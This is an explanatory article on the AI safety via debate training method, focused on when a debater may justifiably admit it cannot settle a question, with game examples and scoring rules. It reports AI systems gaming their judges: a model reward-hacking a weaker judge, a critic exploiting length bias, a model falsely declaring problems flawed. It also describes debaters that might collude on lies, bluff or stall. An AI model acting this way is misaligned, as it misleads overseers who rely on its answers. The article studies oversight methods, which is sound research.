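# Admitting ignorance in AI safety debates: justified admissions and misleading answers

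## Debate as a training method, and the questions it cannot settle

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model. The judge decides which debater won, and the debaters learn from that verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

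Debate addresses a difficulty with training by feedback. In reinforcement learning, a person or another system scores a system's outputs, and developers adjust the system so that high-scoring outputs become more common. A person who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still see whether the robot lands one, but may have no idea whether a long mathematical proof is sound. A system that learns from that person's approval will learn to write whatever looks sound. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this at Google DeepMind when they trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the only source of reward. The rewards it gave kept rising through training, while the share of correct answers rose, peaked and then fell.

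A second system might help such a judge by pointing out a flaw in the answer, because a flaw is often easier to check than a whole answer. This objection may be faulty too, so the first system replies, and they continue until the dispute comes down to something the judge can settle. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, compares this to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. Irving and colleagues also use the example of the board game Go, in which a novice cannot tell whether a professional's move is good but can watch two professionals play on from it and count the score at the end.

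### The game and the holiday example

The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number (the depth limit).
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

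For step 4, Irving and colleagues suggest giving the judge an instruction as simple as choosing the debater who said the most useful true thing. Each debater defends the answer it chooses, not an assigned side. Irving and colleagues also considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but this would make things worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty to give the judge in advance, so the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies and both be rewarded.

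The argument is for training, so once training is over, a system can stop after step 2 and just answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a version in which one debater answers and the other only criticises, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. After training, they too keep only the first answer.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped here would choose Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look better. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and gives up. It does not end when the judge feels sure, because the judge could have felt sure after Bob's first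 statement and again after Alice's second, each time without knowing a relevant fact.

If Alice proposes Alaska for a holiday and Bob counters with Bali, Alice cannot switch to Hawaii, because she would be conceding that Alaska was not the best choice and would lose. This rule would be harsh between people, who expect to learn something as they talk, but in training it keeps debates short. Everything relevant to the holiday (beaches, temperatures, the time of year, passports) forms a large branching tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path through it. If both debaters choose their strongest statement at every turn, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

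### The central claim

The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a debater facing a capable opponent does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines a debate protocol's success in terms of equilibria, which in game theory are situations where neither debater could do better by changing its strategy alone. A protocol succeeds if every equilibrium leads the answering system to the correct answer on almost all questions.

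"AI safety via debate" reports a test on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were picked at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest one had to name its false digit at the start. When the dishonest debater could win with any wrong digit and switch digits along the way, the honest one won only 74.4% of the time. Neither debater could fake a pixel, a protection that arguments in words mostly lack.

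Training results from 2026 give the claim some support. Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics training and rewarded it according to the share of the judge's votes against the answer. The judge then stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. But they had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic became long-winded, exploited the judge's bias toward longer arguments and won on almost every question, even when the answer was right. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably end up fooling the judge unless something restrains them.

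The theoretical case for debate is stronger, but further from practice. It replaces the judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, the program can answer only questions that can be solved in polynomial time. If one adviser gives it evidence to check, it can also settle questions where a "yes" has a short proof. With two opposed debaters, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The debaters take turns, with Alice picking the even-numbered statements and Bob the odd ones. The answer to a question *q* is "yes" if there is a statement *x*₀ such that for every reply *x*₁ there is a further statement *x*₂, and so on, after which the judge's program *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) accepts.

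Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice says how many primes there are below some enormous number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two half-counts must be false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. For numbers of a hundred binary digits, about a hundred halvings reduce a range of more than 10³⁰ numbers to one, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime. Bob can therefore win whenever Alice's total is false, provided he plays correctly.

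The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no errors. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, have since proved that the judge needs to inspect very little of the debate, a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. Other work extends such guarantees to debaters with limited computing power, which raises new difficulties.

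### Where the ignorance can lie

Real debates do not fully meet any of these conditions. The debaters may not know the answer, the debate may be too short to reveal it, or the judge may be unable to follow the arguments.

In the familiar case, the debaters do not know the answer. Even at its best, the model that Kenton and colleagues trained with a critic got about a quarter of its problems wrong. They penalised any solution without a final answer, so the model had no way to admit ignorance.

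Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, used a simple mathematical model to study how the length of a debate affects whether it favours the truth. In the model, the world consists of many separate facts. The debaters know all of them, and each statement truthfully reveals one. Each debater makes *N* statements, and the judge then works out the probability of each answer from the revealed facts. If the question depends on *N* facts or fewer, an honest debater can reveal them all, and the debate favours the truth. If it depends on *N* + 1 facts, the error can be the maximum possible.

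In a small version of one of their constructions, ten switches are all on, and the question is whether they are all on. The judge starts out thinking each switch is equally likely to be on or off, and each debater can make three statements. The debater arguing for "yes" reveals three switches that are on, and the other talks about something irrelevant. Seven switches remain unknown, so the judge puts the chance of "yes" at (½)⁷, or 1 in 128. In the model, a debater scores better the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief. Both expert debaters therefore do best to agree on the wrong answer, "1 in 128", although they know that every switch is on.

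If the question is instead whether an even number of switches are on, the judge stays at 50% whatever the six statements are, which at least looks like doubt. If the judge expects most switches to be off, each new "on" flips its opinion from one confident view to the opposite one. This last kind of failure can be detected. Irving and colleagues propose asking the judge's opinion at several points in a debate to see whether it settles, and Kovařík and Carey propose checking whether the order of speaking changes the result. Neither check would catch the failure in the first question about the switches, where the judge's belief rises gradually from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 128 and the order of speaking makes no difference.

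The judge's own limits are harder to model. A person might be able to check every step of a hundred-statement debate and still lose track of the overall argument, or might hold a belief that no argument will change. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge claims about little-known developments in science and technology. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than two in five judgments wrong. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not help. Results with AI judges are more mixed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge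 at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did less of its own checking after hearing from the critic.

Wherever the ignorance lies, the judge still picks a winner in step 4, and the winner is still rewarded in step 5. Irving and colleagues worried that, on questions too hard to answer, debate would therefore produce wrong or misleading answers that nobody could tell from true ones. They propose that the judge reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified.

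### Four kinds of reply

In the example of the ten switches, the debate cannot settle whether they are all on. "Yes, they are all on" is a right answer, but a debater with three statements cannot prove it and may well lose with it. "Three statements each are too few to settle this" is a justified admission, because an opponent who tried to show that the question can be settled would fail. This admission is about the limits of the debate. The debater does know the answer, so it would be lying if it said "I do not know".

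That lie would be a false claim of ignorance. The complaint about too few statements would be one too if there were only three switches and the debater could reveal them all. A sincere claim of ignorance can still be unjustified, as when a debater has missed an argument that its opponent can produce. "Almost certainly not" is a misleading answer. An answer is misleading if it is wrong or if it is stated with more confidence than the debater has grounds for, so a lucky guess presented as certain also counts.

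Something close to the false claim has already appeared in training. When trained without a critic, Kenton and colleagues' model learned to declare problems flawed, one of several habits associated with high rewards for wrong answers. It occasionally did so even when trained with a critic. The model still had to give a final answer, so declaring a problem flawed was more an excuse than a refusal to answer.

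Justified admissions are much harder to find, partly because experimenters tend to rule them out. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) instructed its AI debaters, "You are not allowed to concede your answer". Carro and colleagues assigned one debater the true statement and the other the false one. Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose whether to agree with the proposed answer, which is closer to the 2018 game, but gave it no third option. The zero-sum reward may also discourage admissions if the judge isn't instructed to credit them. Kenton and colleagues' critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. Conceding that an opponent is right is different from admitting ignorance, but a debater that loses reward for either will presumably learn to avoid both.

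Irving and colleagues write that if human judges turn out to be inadequate for some class of questions, one should ask whether the debate ends in an admission of ignorance or in a deception: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." Elasky and colleagues give a reason for this preference that applies to training. Rewarding a wrong answer teaches a system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while failing to reward a right one only withholds some encouragement. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use a similar ranking to defend a newer protocol that returns no answer, instead of a false one, when a condition it needs does not hold. They add that the protocol would not be very useful if this happened on a large share of the questions people care about.

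## How a debater shows that a question cannot be settled

Irving and colleagues propose a rule that requires the debater both to admit its ignorance and to win the argument about whether that ignorance is justified.

Judges need to reward some admissions of ignorance, because otherwise a debater facing a question that is too hard would do best to guess and defend the guess. But if they rewarded every admission, a debater could win on any question by calling it too hard, which would make debate useless. The opponent therefore gets a chance to show that the question can be settled.

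Under this rule, an admission of ignorance is a claim like any other. One debater defends it, the other attacks it, and one of them wins, so the game stays zero-sum even when the judge gets no answer to the original question. Under a simpler rule, where both debaters lose if the debate is inconclusive, the game would not be zero-sum. Kovařík and Carey warn that penalising both sides in this way gives them a reason to cooperate, possibly at the expense of accuracy.

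### Contesting an admission about the holiday

In the holiday example, Alice could decline to choose and argue that Bali and Alaska are too different for anyone to say with confidence which is better. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali. He defeats her argument only if she cannot respond with an advantage of Alaska that the judge finds incomparable with it.

Suppose Bob says that Bali has nicer beaches, and Alice replies that Alaska has glaciers. If the judge has no idea how to weigh beaches against glaciers, Alice's admission of ignorance stands. But suppose Bob points out that it is February and that the judge mostly wants to swim. Alice can still bring up the glaciers, but a judge who cares much more about swimming can easily compare the two, so Bob wins unless Alice has a better reply.

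Bob claims that some advantage of Bali holds up against every reply. Alice claims that every advantage he could name has a reply that leaves the judge unable to choose. Only one of these claims can be true, and one exchange between strong debaters is enough to test which.

Both debaters could know everything about both places, because Alice's admission is about what the judge can compare. Whether it succeeds therefore depends heavily on the judge. Alice would win every time with a judge who finds all trade-offs baffling, and never with one who always has a preference when pressed. Irving and colleagues do not say how a judge should decide that two advantages are incomparable.

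### A game that outlasts the debate

Their other example leaves much less to the judge's discretion. Suppose the question is which side wins a board game from a given position if both sides play perfectly, and the debate can last at most 100 moves. Alice believes the losing side can hold out longer than that. She says, "This game will go on too long to resolve in 100 steps." The debaters then play from that position. Bob tries to win quickly, and Alice tries to delay her loss. The judge only has to check that the moves are legal, count them, and see whether the game has ended.

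If Bob wins within 100 moves, and Alice has defended as well as anyone could, then his side has a forced win within that limit. Her admission was unjustified, and the judge also learns the answer to the original question. If the game is still going after 100 moves, and Bob has attacked as well as anyone could, then his side has no forced win within 100 moves, but the judge does not learn who would eventually win. Alice may know that Bob's side would win on move 130, and her admission would still be justified, because she admitted only that the debate could not settle the question.

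Bob should be able to choose which side he plays. If White has a quick forced win and Bob has to play Black, he will not win in 100 moves, and the judge will wrongly conclude that the debate was too short. If Bob can pick the side with the better chance of a quick win and still fails, then neither side has a quick win.

The example works because the admission can be tested within the limit it is about, so Alice does not need a longer debate to show that this one is too short. "Bob can force a win within 100 moves" means that he has a move *b*₁ such that, for every reply *a*₁, he has a further move *b*₂, and so on until he wins. The opposite claim is that for every *b*₁ Alice has a reply *a*₁, and so on, so that he does not win within 100 moves. In a game without chance or hidden information, exactly one of these claims is true, and strong players can find out which by playing 100 moves.

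The debater must be able to force the delay, and it is not enough that the game could in principle go on for a long time. Irving and colleagues note that professional games of Go very rarely last more than 400 moves, although mathematicians have constructed artificial ones that last more than 10⁴⁷. Those artificial games do not justify an admission, because a player who wants to win can avoid them.

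### Two small trees

A small game is enough to work out the same idea exactly. Two players, Max and then Min, take one turn each. Each path ends in a number, which Max wants to be high and Min wants to be low. *V* is the number they reach if both play perfectly, and the question is whether *V* is at most 4. The debate allows only two moves, so anything that a third move would reveal counts as unknown. The set-up follows an illustration by Irving and colleagues, with numbers chosen for this example.

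In tree A, Max can go left, where Min chooses between 4 and an unknown value, or right, where Min chooses between 2 and another unknown value. In tree B, Min chooses between an unknown value and 10 on the left, and between 4 and 2 on the right.

An unknown value could be any number, but values above it in the game tree can still have bounds. When Min chooses between 4 and an unknown value, the result is at most 4, because Min can take the 4, but it has no lower bound. When Max chooses between two branches, the result's lower bound is the larger of the branches' lower bounds, and its upper bound is the larger of their upper bounds.

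| Tree | Position | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left: min(4, unknown) | none | 4 |
| A | Right: min(2, unknown) | none | 2 |
| A | *V*: the larger of left and right | none | 4 |
| B | Left: min(unknown, 10) | none | 10 |
| B | Right: min(4, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| B | *V*: the larger of left and right | 2 | 10 |

In tree A, *V* is at most 4 whatever the unknown values are, so the answer is "yes". In tree B, *V* is somewhere between 2 and 10, so the question cannot be settled.

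A debate would reach the same results. Suppose Alice says that two moves cannot settle the question for tree A, and Bob says they can and that the answer is "yes". Bob plays Min and Alice plays Max. If she goes left, he takes the 4, and if she goes right, he takes the 2. The tree contains unknown values, but she cannot make him go to one, so her admission fails.

If Alice says the same about tree B, she goes left. Bob can then take the 10, which does not show that *V* is at most 4, or move to the unknown value, which ends the debate. If he instead tries to prove that the answer is "no", he plays Max and Alice plays Min. She moves to the unknown value if he goes left and takes the 2 if he goes right. Bob cannot prove either answer, so Alice's admission is justified.

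Now suppose the unknown value in tree B is another choice for Max, between 5 and 3. Max would take the 5, so the left branch is min(5, 10) = 5, *V* is max(5, 2) = 5, and the correct answer is "no". A debate with three moves would have proved this, so admitting that the question cannot be settled is justified when the limit is two moves but not when it is three. Whether an admission is justified also depends on the question, since two moves are enough to show that *V* in tree B is at most 12, or that it is more than 1.

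### What such a proof leaves open

A justified admission of this kind therefore applies only to one question and one length of debate. Knowing that the debate was too short is useful to someone who needs the answer, because a longer one may help, but the proof does not establish how much longer it would need to be. One more move is enough in tree B, while even a thousand more might not be enough in another tree.

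The example also depends on treating an unknown value as completely unknown. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model instead averages over what the unknown facts might be, which is why it put the chance that all ten switches were on at 1 in 128 after seeing three of them. A judge reasoning with bounds would have said that the answer could still be either "yes" or "no". Kovařík and Carey mention that a judge could be allowed to ignore uninformative debates, but they do not analyse this option.

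Bounds also have a serious drawback outside board games, where a consideration the judge hasn't heard could nearly always overturn a conclusion. A judge who insisted on bounds would therefore find almost every question open, and debaters would learn to plead ignorance. A useful judge has to dismiss some possibilities as too unlikely to matter, but then a debater can no longer prove that an admission of ignorance is justified the way Alice does for tree B.

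Another difficulty is that a debater can stall. In the board game, Alice is entitled to play for time, because the debaters disagree about whether she can hold out. In a verbal debate, a debater who says that the debate is too short may be able to make that true by stalling. Kovařík and Carey construct questions in which a debater can reveal an apparently fatal problem that its opponent must use a statement to explain away. In some versions, explaining one such problem takes many statements. A debater with enough of these problems could use up the whole debate and then correctly point out that nothing had been settled. Kovařík and Carey suggest a separate debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but add that this may be even harder to judge than the original question.

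The proof also depends on both debaters playing well. If Bob overlooks a quick win, the judge sees 100 moves pass without one and accepts an unjustified admission. If Alice defends badly, the judge may credit Bob with a forced win that does not exist. Irving and colleagues say that debate relies on the two sides being roughly equal in strength, and they propose using the same network for both. This stops one side from overpowering the other, but it does not help if both copies overlook the same winning move.

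Training may also fail to maintain both skills. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which debaters become honest, forget how to point out flaws because there are few to point out, and then lose to a debater that goes back to lying. Similarly, if nearly all the admissions Bob meets are justified, he gets little practice at defeating unjustified ones and could forget how.

Ignorance of a plain fact is different, because there is no game to play out. Irving and colleagues say that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. If Alice says she does not know how it landed, Bob can defeat her by producing evidence, such as a photograph. If he produces none, the judge learns only that Bob had none to show. The judge learns more from the board game, where the rules fix every possible move and strong play tests all of them at once, because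 no rules limit where evidence about a coin might turn up. Even if no evidence exists that could persuade the judge, Alice might have watched the coin land, so her claim of ignorance could still be false.

A debate is thus a more direct test of whether a question can be settled than of what a debater knows. Evidence of what it knows would probably have to come from other questions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a blog post about the theory of debate, describes a model in which a debater may answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". If a debater claims to know things it does not, the opponent invents a similar question and secretly fixes the answer in advance, for example by multiplying two prime numbers and asking for the factors of the product. The opponent then puts this question to a fresh copy of the debater that has not seen the debate, and can prove the copy wrong if it bluffs.

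A reader objected that the copy could reply "I don't know". The researchers responded that many such replies might be evidence that the debater could not reliably answer the original question either. This would require an argument that the questions are about equally hard, which they did not know how to formalise. The same problem arises when a debater admits ignorance. Easily answering other questions makes its admission look suspicious only if those questions really are similar.

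### Debates that can end without an answer

Irving and colleagues describe their rule in words and examples but give no formal protocol in which "undetermined" is a possible verdict. Recent experiments have mostly lacked such a protocol too. Kenton and colleagues told their judge that Alice wins if her final answer is correct and Bob wins if it is not. A solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it counted as incorrect, so failing to prove something had the same result as making a mistake. Elasky and colleagues had the judge mark each debater "correct" or "incorrect" with a confidence from 0.5 to 1. The judge could mark both incorrect, but the closest it could come to saying it didn't know was a confidence of 0.5.

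In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026), each debater keeps a structured list of its claims, evidence and uncertainties. But each also tries to maximise the strength of its overall thesis. That strength depends on how many claims the debater has and how strong they are, so listing an uncertainty does not increase it.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a formal third verdict in its method for comparing models on mathematics when nobody has an answer key. One model writes a question, another answers it, and the first can then criticise the answer. A judge, allowed only a limited amount of effort, upholds the criticism, rejects it or declares it unresolved. If it stays unresolved, the researchers drop the case and neither model gains.

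Two of the three kinds of complaint a critic can make resemble admissions of ignorance. The critic can argue that the question has no definite answer, for instance by giving two incompatible readings of it. If the judge agrees, the case is dropped. The critic can also argue that gaps in the answer make it impossible to check within the budget. This is close to Alice's argument in the board game. If it succeeds, the critic wins because the answer was badly explained, though the question itself may be easy to settle. A model that gives up on a question loses, just as it would with a wrong answer.

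In the main experiment, the eight models produced 1,897 question-answer pairs that passed an initial screening. Every one ended in a win for one side, so the third verdict was never needed. Only 44 disputes went to human judges, who had advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science and could use any tools they liked. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when many questions are too hard to judge.

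In theoretical work, by contrast, a debater loses for making a claim that the debate cannot check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can dispute one of the subclaims or object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it, and Alice lists two-thirds of them as supporting it. If the claim is false, at least one-sixth of all the papers must be wrongly on her list. Bob's chance of finding an error by checking one listed paper at random is then at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or 1 in 4. If Alice instead lists 50 papers out of 99, a single error would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can object to this, and Alice then loses, even if all 50 papers support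 the claim.

Bob has shown only that this argument is too delicate to check, and Alice might have had a sturdier one. Li and colleagues also prove a result about the question itself. Suppose that even the best way of dividing up a claim leaves Bob with a 1 in *ρ* chance of picking a false subclaim at each step, and that there are *d* steps. Then any protocol needs on the order of *ρ*ᵈ human judgments to find the error reliably, provided that it uses only people's verdicts and nothing about how they reach them. With five steps, that is about a thousand judgments if *ρ* is 4 and more than 300 million if *ρ* is 50. This comes closer than the board game to a general proof that a question cannot be settled with a given number of judgments, although a debater would have to show that there is no better way of dividing up the claim.

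The older protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* likewise rejects arguments that are too sensitive, because it provides no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones. Alice must start by answering "yes" or "no". If every argument for either answer is too sensitive, she can expect to lose whichever she gives, and the protocol does not let her answer that the question cannot be settled.

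## How to score an admission against a right or wrong answer

Whether a debater scores higher by admitting ignorance depends on how many points the admission earns and how many an answer would earn instead. This trade-off is simplest for a single agent whose scorer knows the right answers.

### When a single agent should abstain

Suppose an agent scores 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*c* for a wrong answer. If its answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. This exceeds 0 only if *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 0 the threshold is zero, so the agent should guess however little it knows. With *c* = 1 it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with *c* = 9 only if it is more than 90% sure.

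A penalty of 1 makes no difference on yes-or-no questions, because the more likely of two answers always has at least a 50% chance. But an agent that assigns 40%, 30% and 30% to three possible answers should abstain.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify an input. In the version in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the penalty is 1 for an error and *r* for a refusal, and the system should answer only if its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − *r*. A refusal penalty of 0.2 therefore means a threshold of 80%, the same as *c* = 4 above. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system need not know its exact probability, since it would answer at either 88% or 96%. For the same reason, an abstention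 reveals little about how sure the agent was. If the threshold is 90%, the agent may have been 89% sure or had no idea.

A reward *a* for abstaining raises the threshold to (*a* + *c*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1, a reward of 0.5 raises it from 50% to 75%, and a reward of 0.8 raises it to 90%, the same threshold as a penalty of 9 with no reward. The threshold depends on where the score for abstaining falls between the scores for a wrong answer and a right one. The agent never gains by answering if abstaining earns as much as a right answer, and never gains by abstaining if it earns no more than a wrong one. The model that Kenton and colleagues penalised for leaving out a final answer was roughly in the second position.

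Rewards of this kind can train language models directly when there is an answer key, but debate is meant for questions without one. When a fallible judge scores the answer, *p* becomes the chance that the judge marks it right. An agent with a 40% chance of being right and a 95% chance of convincing the judge would answer even with *c* = 9.

### Right answers, wrong answers and admissions

In a debate, the score for an admission also depends on the opponent's reply. Suppose Alice gives the right answer and Bob says that the question cannot be settled. Under the rule that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, Alice wins if she can demonstrate her answer within the debate. If she can't, as with the ten switches, Bob's admission is justified and Alice loses even though her answer is true. This verdict is defensible because the judge could not tell her answer from a lucky guess, but it teaches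 Alice to withhold answers she knows but cannot demonstrate.

Suppose Bob gives a wrong answer and Alice admits ignorance. If the question cannot be settled, Alice wins. If it can be settled, neither deserves to win, because Bob's answer is false and a better opponent would have defeated Alice's admission. Bob can't easily defeat it himself, since he would have to abandon his own answer and argue for the right one. The 2018 rule does not cover this case. Irving and colleagues fill part of the gap by also instructing the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the other debater has exposed, even if the debate never answers the original question. Alice can then win by showing that one of Bob's statements is misleading, without knowing the answer herself.

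If Alice finds nothing to expose in Bob's answer, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes rules for debates between people in which an argument counts as correct if the opponent cannot show a flaw in it. Under those rules, Alice would lose to Bob's wrong answer if she only said that she did not know. The 2018 rule instead requires Bob to show that the question can be settled. The rules in *Writeup* do allow smaller admissions with little penalty, since a debater may concede an objection, make it part of their own argument, and carry on.

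Both debaters may also admit ignorance, since Irving and colleagues allow the two answers to be the same. Their rule then gives no verdict, because neither debater is arguing that the question can be settled. If the judge tosses a coin, each debater has a 50% chance of winning. With a reliable judge, a debater would abandon its admission only if it could actually settle the question, and the better chance of winning that way stops debaters from pleading ignorance about everything. But if the judge is unreliable, a debater should bluff whenever the bluff has a better than even chance of working, even if its answer is probably wrong.

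That threshold of 50% comes from the win-or-lose verdict. The judge can demand stronger evidence before ruling against an admission, but a developer who wants debaters to be 90% sure before answering has no penalty *c* to adjust. One remedy is to score each debater separately and then subtract the opponent's score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, credit this method to Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), who used it for forecasters. The game is still zero-sum. Bob's score is the same whether Alice answers or abstains, so subtracting it doesn't affect her choice, and the threshold again depends on *c*. The last column of the table uses *c* = 9 and gives zero points for abstaining.

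| Alice | Bob | Winner under the 2018 rule | Alice's score minus Bob's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Wrong answer | Alice, if the central claim of debate holds | +10 |
| Right answer | Admission | Alice if she can demonstrate the answer, otherwise Bob | +1 |
| Admission | Wrong answer | Alice if the question cannot be settled or she exposes Bob; otherwise open | +9 |
| Admission | Admission | Open | 0 |

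The subtraction works well for forecasters because they cannot change each other's scores, but debaters can. If Alice persuades the judge that Bob's right answer is wrong, his score falls from 1 to −9 and hers rises by 10. A heavier penalty for errors makes Alice more careful about her own answer, but it also increases her gain from falsely accusing Bob.

Ideally, honesty would be the best strategy whatever the opponent did, even with such attacks allowed. Li and colleagues prove this for their protocol on every individual question, given the kind of judge they assume. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* also uses zero-sum payoffs, but gives a weaker guarantee that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, and finding that reply may require complicated knowledge of the strategy.

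### Why a losing debater gambles

A Go player who is behind may start a large, risky fight. On average this makes the final score worse, but it improves the chance of winning, and a narrow loss is no better than a heavy one. Irving and colleagues expect losing debaters to take similar risks when only winning counts. A debater might harmlessly look for a subtle argument that could turn out to be important, or might lie.

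Irving and colleagues suggest letting the judge give Alice any score from −1 to 1 and Bob the opposite. Suppose Alice is losing and can either admit that she cannot support her answer, for a score of −0.2, or try a bluff that has a 10% chance of earning 1 and a 90% chance of earning −1. If only winning counts, she should bluff, because the admission never wins. With graded scores, the bluff earns −0.8 on average, so she should admit it. But the judge then has to rate how well each side did in addition to picking a winner, and Irving and colleagues are unsure how to ask people for such scores.

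*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a blog post on the theory of debate, proposes a different remedy that gives up the zero-sum condition. The judge scores each turn separately. A debater gains 1 for an apparently decisive refutation, gets 0 for conceding or for saying something unconvincing, and loses 2 when its opponent refutes it. A debater whose lie succeeds for one turn and is then refuted scores −1 in total, so conceding is better. If the penalty were only 1, a refuted lie would score 0, the same as conceding, and the lie would score 1 if the debate ended before the reply. With a penalty of 2, lying scores better on average than conceding only if the lie has a better than even chance of escaping refutation.

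The post quotes an objection from Kovařík in which pointing out a flaw would raise a debater's chance of winning by 5% but would also have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but may stay silent if confusion makes both sides lose. The proposed payoffs have a similar weakness. If debaters can always find something that sounds like a refutation, even an honest debater may resign at once to avoid repeated losses of 2, so its resignation is not evidence of who was right. According to an edit, the post offers little argument for preferring payoffs that are not zero-sum.

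A win-or-lose verdict can sometimes show, on its own, how well supported a claim is. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025), a politician listening to two economists announces that examples from countries with seven-letter names will count for more. The criterion is irrelevant to the decision, but it favours the economist who has more examples. If one example in ten meets it, an economist with 40 independent examples has a 98.5% chance of having at least one that does, while an economist with five has a 41% chance. Such a rule could expose a debater who presents a thinly supported claim as a well-supported one, provided that the number of examples is a fair guide to the truth.

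### Stating confidence in each point

In the debates that Irving and colleagues propose, a debater can win by refuting a single point. This keeps debates short, but it works badly for arguments built from several weak pieces of evidence, which may be strong as a whole even if the debater expects one or two pieces to be wrong. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. The judge then needs a way to recognise overstatement, and picking whichever confidence figure looks better does not work.

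Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and its opponent says 99.99%. The judge finds out whether the claim is true and chooses the debater whose figure was closer. The opponent wins every time the claim is true, so the honest debater loses 98% of the time. Training the debaters to win would teach both of them to exaggerate.

A logarithmic score reverses the result. Each debater scores the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and the reward is the difference between the two scores. When the claim is true, the honest debater loses by ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.020. When the claim is false, the honest debater wins by ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.30, because it gave that outcome a probability of 2% and its opponent gave it 0.01%. The honest debater's average gain is 0.02 × 5.30 − 0.98 × 0.020, or about 0.086 nats (units of information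 based on the natural logarithm). Over a hundred such claims, it typically loses 98 by a total of 2.0 nats and wins two by a total of 10.6.

A proper scoring rule gives a debater the best expected score for reporting its true belief. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) gives the logarithmic and quadratic scores as examples. One version of the quadratic score is 1 − (*y* − *x*)², where *y* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is not. The two rules differ most in how they treat false certainty. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) notes that saying 0% about something that might happen gives an expected logarithmic score of minus infinity, but a poor but finite expected quadratic score.

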